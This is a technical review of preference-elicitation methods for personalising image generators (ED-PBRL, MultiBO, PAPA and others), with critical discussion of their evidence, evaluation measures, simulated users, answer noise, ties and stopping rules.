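The Frank-Wolfe algorithm finds the best design in small steps:

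1. For each word, calculate how much the objective would improve if a policy used the word slightly more often.
2. Find the prompt with the highest total improvement. In general this is a reinforcement learning problem, but here a word's value doesn't depend on the words before it, so the program only has to take the best word from each list.
3. Mix this prompt into the policy, in whatever proportion raises the objective most.
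4. Repeat, for about 100 rounds in the experiments.

After n rounds, the distance from the best possible value is at most a constant divided by n + 2. Each round adds at most one word from each list to a policy, so the final policies use at most about 100 words from any one list.

The formula wrongly gives the same value to some pairs of policies that aren't equally useful. Suppose two policies choose between "sunny" and "misty". If each picks at random, they choose the same word half the time, and those comparisons don't reveal which word the user prefers. If one always picks "sunny" and the other always picks "misty", every comparison is useful. The formula gives both cases the same value because the average policy is the same. The error comes from a step in the proof that treats two draws as independent even when they are the same draw.

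As printed, the objective doesn't encourage the policies to differ, although Schacht and colleagues argue that it does. The algorithm also starts all four policies from the same point and gives them the same gradient, so they should stay identical. The questions would still vary, because the program draws each word at random. With four identical policies, the true information is three quarters of what the formula gives, and with two it is half.

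**Tests with simulated tastes.** In the first test, the preference vector was the CLIP embedding of a sentence such as "An image with warm colors depicting bright sunshine". Two other sentences described medieval and technological images. The program used 10 to 110 episodes (60 to 660 answers), and Schacht and colleagues averaged the results over 25 runs.

ED-PBRL estimated the vector more accurately than choosing words at random did. It also made fewer mistakes in predicting which prompt the user would choose in 5,000 new pairs, whose prompts used words the program had not seen. But the simulated user judged prompts by the same embeddings that the program used, so the model could represent everything in the user's taste.

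The paper also proves that its Fisher information controls the estimation error, but the proof doesn't cover this test. The proof assumes that the squared length of the preference vector is at most 1/λ. The test used a λ of 100, which limits the length to 0.1, but its vectors had length 1.

In the second test, a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, took the place of a person. It saw four images and a description of one of ten styles, such as watercolour, noir or cyberpunk, and picked the image that fitted best. With λ at 100 and 50 training episodes, ED-PBRL predicted 60.4% of the held-out choices, compared with 51.1% for random words and 25% for guessing.

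ED-PBRL's lead over random words varied greatly between styles. ED-PBRL was 28 percentage points better for cyberpunk and 23 for ancient scenes, but random words were 23 points better for forests, 11 for landscapes and 4 for noir. With this much variation across only ten styles, the average lead of about 9 points has a standard error of about 5, so it could be partly or entirely due to chance.

The test questions may also have favoured ED-PBRL. Schacht and colleagues collected 60 episodes for each combination of method and style and held out ten of them for testing, so each method was tested on its own kind of question. ED-PBRL is designed to choose prompts that differ a lot, and choices between very different images may be easier to predict.

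ED-PBRL stayed near 60% with anywhere from 10 to 50 episodes, while random words did much worse with fewer episodes. Its advantage was therefore largest at 10 episodes, or 60 answers, which is closest to what a real user would accept. Collecting another 240 answers barely improved ED-PBRL's predictions.

These results are for λ = 100. The researchers also tried 0.1, 1 and 10, but the paper gives exact accuracies only for 100, the strongest penalty, so it's hard to say how far the advantage depends on λ. With such a strong penalty and only 60 answers, the estimated vector points roughly in the direction of a simple sum. Each question adds the embedding of the chosen prompt minus the average embedding of the four prompts. A weaker penalty lets the vector fit individual answers more closely, which is risky when estimating 768 numbers from so few answers.

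A preliminary study had one real participant, who asked for green images of forests and nature. The paper shows the images each method produced for this person but gives no measure of accuracy. *Efficient Generative Models Personalization via Optimal Experimental Design*, an earlier workshop version by Schacht, Mutny and colleagues, says in its abstract that the method needs "substantially fewer" questions than random selection, but the later abstract leaves out "substantially".

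**Prompts without a fixed vocabulary.** In the 2026 revision, Schacht and colleagues replace the word lists with four copies of GPT-2, a small language model, already trained to write image prompts. They train the copies further to write prompts whose embeddings are far apart. This version avoids the flaw in the formula because it measures the spread of the four actual prompts in each question. With this training, the average cosine similarity between different copies' prompts fell from 0.185 to 0.140. The prompts became more varied, but this comparison doesn't show whether the answers to them reveal more about a user.

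ED-PBRL aims to learn a person's taste, and what it learns is easy to reuse. Once the program has learned that someone likes sunny images, it can add suitable words to a new prompt such as "a photo of a gate". But it can't learn preferences about details the prompt doesn't specify. If a user picks an image because of where a tree stands, the program attributes the choice to the words in the prompt.

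*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation* (2026) is another way to arrive at a prompt. It asks informative questions about what the user intends, so it targets the current request rather than the user's general taste.

### Settings inside the generator

Alice wants a picture of the street where she grew up, but rewording her prompt no longer helps. MultiBO, a method by Rajagopalan and colleagues, keeps the prompt fixed and changes how the generator turns it into an image. It uses SDXL, a diffusion model whose latent code has about 16,000 numbers, far too many to search with 50 answers.

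MultiBO instead adjusts the network's self-attention, the part that relates areas of an image to one another and so affects layout, shape and texture. It warps the self-attention features as if they were a picture. One group of settings shifts, scales, rotates or shears them as a whole, and another bends them around nine grid points. It does this only during the first fifth of the denoising steps, and the remaining steps turn the result into a coherent image.

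Even this space doesn't guarantee plausible images. The researchers had to limit the size of each change, for example to a rotation of 60 degrees. Warping for too many steps produced unlikely images, and changing the early layers of the network could destroy any resemblance to the starting image.

A Gaussian process represents how satisfied the user would be with each setting. In every round, the program does the following:

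1. Update the Gaussian process with the latest choice.
2. Find the best setting so far, and the setting with the highest expected improvement over it.
3. Place four new settings along the line between these two.
4. Move each one by a random amount, mostly in the directions in which predicted satisfaction changes fastest.
5. Generate the four images and ask the user which are closest to the target.

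The line gives the user both safe and adventurous options, and the random moves keep the four images from looking alike. This is preferential Bayesian optimisation, which searches for one image the user likes. The program doesn't calculate how much information an answer would give. What it learns applies to one prompt and one starting image, so finding Alice's street would reveal little about which shoes she likes.

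Real people answered the questions in the main experiment. Each target was an existing picture, which may make the task easier than Alice's, since she has only a memory to compare with. It also let the researchers measure how close the results came, using the cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings (higher is better) and LPIPS, a measure of visual difference (lower is better).

| Method after 50 rounds | CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
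|---|---|---|
| Person answers, warping space | 0.936 | 0.550 |
| CLIP similarity answers, warping space | 0.925 | 0.648 |
| LPIPS answers, warping space | 0.911 | 0.592 |
| Same method in a 100-number part of the latent code | 0.801 | 0.673 |

The last row is the most direct evidence about which space to search. With the same optimisation method, searching part of the latent code gave much worse results than searching the warps.

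The person also beat both automatic respondents, even on the measure each one used to choose its answers. Rajagopalan and colleagues conclude that people notice things such measures miss, and can switch their attention between the whole image and its details. That would explain better images, but it is less clear why the person would also get a better LPIPS score than the respondent that used LPIPS. They ran three trials for each target and reported no margins of error for these figures, so chance may have played a part.

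Thirty outside volunteers then picked the two results closest to each target. MultiBO had a win rate of 71% when a person answered and 32% when LPIPS answered. DEMON, an earlier method that adjusts the noise in a diffusion model, had a win rate of 16% when a person chose among its images. The comparison with DEMON is the fairest because it also used human choices. Some other baselines improved general measures of image quality and received no information about the target, so they had little chance of matching it.

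MultiBO's main comparisons don't include random warps, so they can't show how much of its success came from choosing the images well rather than from having a good search space and a person to answer.

When Rajagopalan and colleagues tested pairs, 50 rounds of choosing between two images gave a CLIP similarity of 0.81 and an LPIPS of 0.68, compared with 0.94 and 0.55 for four images. The pairs hardly helped, since IterComp, a generator trained on other people's preferences, reached 0.85 and 0.70 without any feedback from the user. With six images per round, LPIPS improved only from 0.55 to 0.54, and with ten it worsened to 0.64, which the researchers attribute to users having too much choice.

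This comparison counts rounds, though, and a user who sees four images per round sees twice as many as one who sees two. Each choice among four can also carry more information. A test with equal answering time would be fairer to pairs.

MultiBO sometimes stalls when the images are already close to the target, because the user has to choose between equally good options. Rajagopalan and colleagues also acknowledge that warping limits what can change. It works well for moving a house that is too far to the left or correcting the curve of a road. If Alice's street had a fountain and the starting image has none, warping the features may never produce one.

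### Changing the generator

All of these methods search for a point in a space and leave the generator unchanged. *PAPA* (Sarkar, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts a diffusion model's weights in response to a user's feedback, so that the model makes more of the images the user prefers. Sarkar and colleagues say their code fine-tunes the model on generated images at each step of the interaction.

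The usual way to do this is to train a reward model, then fine-tune the generator to increase the reward. Sarkar and colleagues argue that a reward model typically needs more preference data than one person can provide, so PAPA doesn't use one. A second version, EPAPA, reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning, which matters if the user is waiting.

This approach could represent tastes that a single preference vector can't, such as a liking for both warm and cool images but not the dull ones in between. But it would spread the taste across the weights of a large network, so a shop couldn't read it the way it could read a list of attributes, and would have no simple score for ranking its catalogue. The shop would also need separate changes to the model for each customer.

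PAPA searches for images the user likes, which can come from a whole region of possible images and don't have to match one target. Sarkar and colleagues report experiments on class-conditioned tasks, in which the generator makes images of a given category, and on finer distinctions. In their abstract, they say the feedback came from users in real time, but they don't specify whether those users were people or simulations, or which methods PAPA outperformed. The abstract therefore offers little evidence on how PAPA compares with choosing images at random or learning a preference vector.

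## Testing the procedure and judging the result

Saravanan and colleagues compared DiffBED's estimate with a known preference vector, Schacht and colleagues tested how well ED-PBRL predicted new choices, and Rajagopalan and colleagues looked at MultiBO's final images. A method can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. In *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025) ran search methods on standard mathematical functions, with a simulated judge comparing two points at a time. After 30 rounds on one function, the point recommended by an existing rule called EUBO fell 0.016 short of the maximum, while a rival's fell 0.029 short. But the rival's model ordered 82% of random pairs correctly, compared with 77% for EUBO's. EUBO would therefore suit Alice, who wants one picture, while the rival would suit a shop that has to rank a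 catalogue.

### Cosine similarity to the true vector

In a simulation, the researchers choose the preference vector, so they can calculate its cosine similarity to the estimate. But the program produces a whole posterior distribution, and there are two ways to turn it into one number.

Suppose the true taste in the running example is East. After the shopper picks A over C, East and South each have a probability of 0.4404, and North and West each have 0.0596. East has a cosine of 1 with itself, West has −1, and North and South have 0. If the program draws tastes from the posterior, their average cosine with East is 0.4404 − 0.0596, or 0.381. The posterior mean is (0.381, −0.381), which points halfway between East and South. Its cosine with East is 0.707.

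When all the candidate vectors have length 1, the two figures are related:

average cosine over draws = length of the posterior mean × cosine of the posterior mean

Here the mean has a length of 0.539. It gets shorter as the draws disagree more, so uncertainty lowers the average over draws but not the cosine of the mean. A shop that ranks its catalogue by the posterior mean may care more about the cosine of the mean. Either figure is fine as long as it is labelled, since one is almost twice the other. Saravanan and colleagues averaged over draws in their pair experiment, so the same runs would score at least as high by the cosine of the posterior mean.

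If the images vary equally in all directions, the cosine between the estimated and true preference vectors also determines how often the estimate puts a random pair in the right order. The probability is 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the vectors in degrees, so a cosine of 0.6 gives 70% and a cosine of 0.9 gives 86%.

Real catalogues don't vary equally in all directions, so estimates with the same cosine can rank items very differently. For an East shopper, an estimate halfway between East and South has a cosine of 0.707. It ranks a shop's shoes perfectly if they differ only in warmth, but gives them all the same score if they range from cool and plain to warm and ornate.

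### Measures that work with real people

The program can be tested on a real shopper by having it predict which of two new images the shopper will pick, since the shopper's true preference vector is unknown. The shopper's inconsistency limits how accurate these predictions can be. In the running example, a program given the true taste, East, would predict 83% of choices correctly, averaged over all six pairs of the four images. A program using the posterior mean after one answer would average 71%, which should be compared with 83% rather than 100%.

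Accuracy also doesn't reflect how confident the predictions were. The log score accounts for this by averaging −log₂ of the probability that the program gave to the shopper's choice, so lower is better. A program that always predicts 50:50 scores 1 bit. One that always gives its predicted choice a 90% probability but is right 60% of the time scores 1.42 bits, which is worse than always predicting 50:50. If it gave a 60% probability instead, it would score 0.97 bits.

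For Alice, the quality of the final image matters most, but that quality depends on the generator and the starting image as well as the questions. A related measure is the number of rounds people need before they are satisfied. In *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences*, Li, Liao and Holz (2025) asked people to give photographs a certain look, such as "warm", by repeatedly choosing from a gallery of variants. Their program, Meta-PO, starts from models of earlier users' preferences. People who used it needed 5.86 rounds on average, compared with 9.54 without the earlier users' data. They also reported being more satisfied with the results, which makes it less likely that they gave up sooner. But a gallery round shows more than two images, so six rounds aren't comparable to six pairs. A satisfied user may also leave before the program has learned much about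 their general taste.

The average number of answers needed to reach the target can mislead when some people never reach it. If one method satisfies half its users after 10 answers and never satisfies the rest, its average among the successes is 10. It looks faster than a method that satisfies everyone after 15, though most shops would prefer the second method. Results should include the share of people who reached the target as well as the average.

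EIG does not measure success, because it is only a forecast and assumes that the choice model is right. A fall in the posterior's entropy also depends on that assumption, so it is not a measure of success either.

Another option is to measure the same people twice. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* describes a method that learns people's attitudes to risk and delay by asking the most informative question each time. In a survey of 2,000 people in the United States, its estimates were more stable over time than those from other methods. Stability is persuasive only if the estimates are also accurate, because a program that ignored all the answers and returned its prior would be perfectly stable. DOSE's estimates were also more accurate than those from established methods, but this comparison didn't include random questions.

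### What simulated people leave out

A simulated shopper usually has exactly the kind of taste that the program can represent and makes exactly the mistakes that the choice model assumes. This makes every method that uses the model look better than it would with real people, and EIG benefits twice because it also uses the model to choose the pairs.

Suppose the program assumes a sharpness of 10. After the shopper picks A over C, it gives East and South a combined probability of 99.995%. Such an answer is wrong about once in 22,000 times if the simulated shopper also has a sharpness of 10, but 12% of the time if a real shopper has a sharpness of 2. The EIG of asking about A and C again would then be almost zero, so a program that uses EIG wouldn't repeat the question, though random selection might.

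The choice of simulated person can change which method performs best. Erarslan and colleagues designed their method, CPBO, for judges who sometimes see no difference between two options. When their simulated judges always had a preference, EUBO made the best final recommendations. CPBO did better than EUBO once the judges were set to call about 10% of random pairs equal. Part of that lead came from the simulation, because the judges followed the same model of ties that CPBO assumes.

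A tougher simulation would give the shopper habits that the program doesn't account for. The shopper could judge images with a different encoder, sometimes click at random, favour the image on the left or change their taste halfway through. If the methods still rank in the same order, the result is more likely to hold for people. The language model that tested ED-PBRL took the actual images as input instead of using the program's encoder, which makes it a harder test than DiffBED's simulated witness. However, it had no taste of its own and couldn't get tired.

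### A fair test

Comparing results across papers rarely settles which method is best. As Kerrigan and colleagues point out, researchers often test methods on different versions of the same problem, with different numbers of rounds and different training. To measure the benefit of choosing pairs well, a test should keep everything else the same:

1. Every method uses the same images, encoder, prior, choice model and update.
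2. Every method gets the same number of answers, with the same number of images per question, and the same computing time.
3. One of the methods is random selection.
4. Before the session, the researchers draw test pairs at random from images that no method is allowed to show. Every method has to predict the answers to these same pairs.

Researchers have to choose the test pairs independently of the methods because some questions are easier to predict than others. After the first answer in the running example, EIG selects A against D, and the program gives each image a 50% chance of being preferred. If researchers scored EIG on its own questions, it would seem to have learned nothing. A method that favours very different images, as ED-PBRL does, could seem better than it is because its questions may be easier to predict.

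The settings used for each method also affect the comparison. Erarslan and colleagues gave all their methods the same starting points, but one rival needed settings that its inventors had derived from the true scores, which aren't available when a program questions a person. Erarslan and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the rival an unfair advantage.

With 20 test pairs, one shopper's accuracy has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so comparing methods takes many more answers. To distinguish 70% accuracy from 65% reliably, a study that tests each method on a separate group needs about 1,400 test answers per method, or 20 from each of 70 shoppers. Fewer can be enough if each shopper answers questions from both methods in random order and the program keeps a separate posterior for each method. Fatigue and differences between people then affect both methods equally.

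Researchers should calculate margins of error by comparing whole sessions. Reshuffling the answers within a session doesn't work properly for an adaptive method, because each question depends on the earlier answers. Aczel and colleagues resampled whole raters, but they still urge caution about their results on two data sets where a program had chosen the pairs.

### Dew's study of clothing preferences

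*Adaptive Preference Measurement with Unstructured Data* (Dew, 2025) tested adaptive questions on real people. The method represents items of clothing as embeddings and models each person's taste with a Gaussian process. In one set of studies, described in the online appendix, people said on a five-point scale which of two items they preferred and how strongly. After 40 questions, they judged random pairs that the program had not used.

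| How the program chose pairs | How it predicted new answers | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Copied the answer to the most similar earlier pair | 61.7% |
| Most uncertain pair | Gaussian process | 73.6% |
| Pair that should reduce uncertainty across all items | Gaussian process | 71.9% |

The standard errors are below two percentage points, so chance can't explain the 12-point gap between the first two rows. But besides using random pairs, the baseline used a much cruder prediction rule. No group used a Gaussian process to learn from random pairs, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the choice of pairs.

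The accuracy figures are also somewhat too high, because Dew counted a "no preference" answer as liking both items. Still, the study shows that 40 answers from a real person can support useful predictions about clothes that person hasn't seen. The program that chose the most uncertain pairs predicted more than half the answers correctly for 84% of people, compared with 67% for the random baseline.

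### Careless answers and position effects

Online studies attract many people who answer badly. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, collected data from 635 people and kept 360. They excluded people who took part more than once, gave inconsistent personal details, had a poor record on the recruitment site or spent less than a second on each photograph.

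Aczel and colleagues show how much such people can distort a ranking. Their raters compared pictures from 28 image compression methods. Only some of the raters had passed checks of their colour vision, contrast sensitivity and screen. The researchers resampled the raters thousands of times and counted how often each analysis found the method that had won an official competition.

| Raters | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | With an estimate of each rater's reliability |
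|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened | 23.6% | 61.4% |

Estimating reliability helped a lot with the unscreened raters, but screening helped more. Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of analysis and paid for the data. Estimating reliability requires several raters with many answers each. It doesn't transfer well to personal taste, because it gives a low reliability to raters who disagree with the consensus, and a shopper who disagrees with everyone may simply have unusual taste. For a single shopper, the program has to rely on answering times and on whether the shopper repeats their own choices.

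Some people also favour one side of the screen. The program can allow for this by adding a constant b to the choice model:

P(left image) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [s(left) − s(right)] − b))

If b is 0.4, the shopper picks the left of two equally good images 60% of the time. This bias is mostly harmless if the program assigns the sides at random. But if it always puts the warmer image on the left, a habit of clicking left looks just like a taste for warm colours. Neither Aczel and colleagues nor Erarslan and colleagues include order effects in their models.

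### Ties and differences too small to see

Forcing people to choose between images they like equally creates false evidence. Suppose a North shopper, who doesn't care about warmth, has to choose between A and B. If they happen to click A, the program raises the probability of East from 25% to 49% and leaves North at 25%.

Erarslan and colleagues let the judge answer "no difference" and model that answer with a just-noticeable difference, γ, the smallest gap between two scores that a person notices. With Δ for the true difference between the scores and s for the standard deviation of the random error in perceiving it:

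P(no difference) = Φ((γ − Δ) / s) − Φ((−γ − Δ) / s)

The person prefers the first option if the perceived difference is above γ, prefers the second if it is below −γ, and otherwise says "no difference". If s is 0.85, which roughly matches a sharpness of 2, and γ is 0.5, the North shopper says "no difference" about A and B 44% of the time, while an East shopper does so 4% of the time. That answer correctly raises the probabilities of North and South to 46% each, whereas a forced choice would have misled the program.

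CPBO learns γ during the session and uses it to choose the next option. To limit the number of options that must be made, it makes one new option per round and compares it with the previous one. In simulations where judges would call between 10% and 34% of random pairs equal, its final recommendations were better on average than those of competing methods on all seven test functions. It lost this lead when the researchers switched off its model of ties.

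Three operators also tried the procedure in a food laboratory, where they adjusted a machine that makes plant-based meat. Each operator compared the latest product with the previous one for 30 rounds and said "no difference" two to four times. All three were satisfied with the final settings, and none found better ones by hand in up to four further attempts. The trial had no competing method, so it shows that the procedure is practical but not that it beats the alternatives. Ties made up roughly 10% of the answers, which is about the rate at which CPBO began to outperform EUBO in the simulations, so the gain from modelling ties could be small with people like these operators.

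The format of the question affects how often people report ties. Ou and colleagues compared six formats, including a single rating, a choice between two options and several kinds of ranking. Participants adjusted the colours of photographs or the settings of a text summariser. Rankings took longer per round than pairs. When people could mark items as equal, they did so more often in rankings than in pairs. In the text task, they also ticked "I don't know" more often in a ranking that didn't allow ties, so some of those answers probably meant that the items seemed equal.

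Ou and colleagues recommend a ranking that allows ties and lets people show how far apart the items are. It produced the highest satisfaction scores, but those scores, like EIG, are estimates from the optimiser's own model. The formats hardly differed in measured changes to the photographs, such as contrast and tint. The optimiser also discarded ties and "I don't know" answers when it learned from pairs and rankings, so the study can't show how useful those answers would have been. Ou and colleagues wrote the paper in 2022 and published it in 2026 without new experiments.

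### Fatigue and changing tastes

People develop shortcuts as well as getting tired during a long series of questions. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022), in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, tracked people's eye and mouse movements while they chose between sums of money or between products described by lists of features. As the session went on, people relied more on habits that suited the task, such as comparing only one or two features. Each answer made the estimates of their preferences more precise, but later answers were less informative about how they behave elsewhere. The estimates best predicted behaviour outside the task after as few as seven questions.

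This may matter less for images, because people can take in a picture at a glance and have no list of features to skip. A shopper could still learn to look only at the heels. Test pairs at the end of the session wouldn't reveal this, since the shopper would answer them with the same shortcut. A better check would be a different task, such as having the shopper pick shoes from an ordinary shop page a week later.

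A shopper may also discover what they like as they see more shoes. Their later answers are then better, but the program treats the change as a series of mistakes. It can give older answers less weight, for instance by multiplying the log-probability of each past answer by 0.95 after every round. But fifty answers would then have a total weight of only about 18, which loses a lot of information if the shopper's taste never changed. This weighting therefore makes sense only if a pilot shows that tastes shift.

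### A pilot and a session with built-in checks

A pilot with about 30 people can settle most of the choices that the program needs. Each person answers more questions than the final version will ask, and some pairs appear twice, well apart and with the sides swapped. If a person picks their favourite of a pair with probability p, they make the same choice both times with probability:

r = p² + (1 − p)²

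In the running example, an East shopper repeats their choice between A and C 79% of the time. That rate implies p = 0.88, which has log-odds of about 2. If the two scores differ by 1, the sharpness is also about 2. Ten repeated pairs from one person are too few to estimate sharpness reliably, because the repeat rate would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With 300 repeated pairs from the whole pilot, the standard error falls to a little over two points.

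In practice the score differences vary and depend on the unknown preference vector. The program can run the update on the pilot answers with several sharpness values and keep the one with the best log score on new pairs. This value will often be lower than the one estimated from the repeat rate, because people can be consistent about features that the encoder misses. The program should use the lower value, since it reflects how well the model predicts people's answers. A large gap between the two values is a reason to try another encoder.

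Dew also used earlier respondents' answers to tune the model, by maximising the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. Tuning for accuracy was harder because the optimiser had trouble converging. In the rating studies, settings from the pre-test gave a correlation of 0.353 on new items, while settings tuned automatically for each person gave 0.349. A pilot may therefore be more useful for finding faults than for tuning.

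In the real sessions, about ten of the fifty pairs should be random. For each of these, the program records its prediction before the shopper answers, then uses the answer to update its estimate as usual. Ten answers give only a rough measure of accuracy for one shopper, but 100 shoppers provide 1,000 answers, enough to measure overall accuracy to within about 1.5 percentage points. The program should also repeat two or three pairs and record how long each answer takes.

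| Warning sign | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Predictions claim 90% and come true 60% of the time | Sharpness too high, or a taste the model can't represent |
| People repeat their choices, but predictions are poor | The encoder misses what they care about |
| People often contradict themselves on repeated pairs | Carelessness, weak preferences or nearly identical images |
| People pick the same side after the images swap places | A habit of clicking on one side |
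| Many ties on pairs with a high EIG | The encoder detects differences that people can't see or don't care about |
| Answers get faster and predictions get worse | Fatigue or shortcuts |
| Late answers contradict early ones but agree with each other | A change of taste |
| EIG rises again late in the session | The choice model is wrong for the images now on screen |

Several of these signs have more than one possible cause, and the random pairs help to separate them. If predictions are good on random pairs but poor on pairs selected using EIG, the model probably fails on the unusual images that tend to score highly on EIG. If predictions are poor on both, the encoder or the sharpness is a more likely cause.

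### When to stop

The safest stopping rule is a fixed number of answers, chosen from the pilot. If accuracy on random pairs stops improving after 30 answers in the pilot, there is little reason to ask for 50. A person looking for one image should also have a button to end the session when they see it.

Stopping when EIG falls below a threshold saves questions if the model is right, but the program stops too soon if it assumes too high a sharpness. If it assumes a sharpness of 10, two answers in the running example (A over C, then A over D) raise the probability of East to almost 100%, and every remaining pair has an EIG close to zero. If the shopper's sharpness is really 2, the probability of East is only 78%. Requiring a minimum number of questions protects against stopping too soon.

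A shop can instead stop asking questions when its recommendations settle, for instance when the top ten shoes have stayed the same for five answers. This rule ignores uncertainty that wouldn't change what the shopper sees. But the list can also stay the same because the prior is too strong or because the recent questions had nothing to do with the shoes at the top. Asking about a few pairs from the top of the list would test whether the list is right.

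Results on random check pairs shouldn't determine when an individual session ends. If the session stops as soon as the program predicts five of these pairs in a row correctly, a program that guesses at random has a 25% chance of stopping within 20 check pairs, and its record over the last five would look perfect.
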